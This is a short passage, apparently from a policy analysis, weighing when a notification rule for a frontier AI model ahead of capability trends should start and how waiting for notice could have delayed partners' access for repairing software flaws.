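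Starting the clock on February 24, when Anthropic's staff first got the model, might not have helped, because that early version was only about 3 months ahead of trend, well short of the margin. To give an earlier warning, the rule would have to make developers test the final version and wait for the notice to go out before giving anyone outside the company access. That could have delayed the partners' access by up to 18 days, when they needed the model to find and repair flaws in important software.
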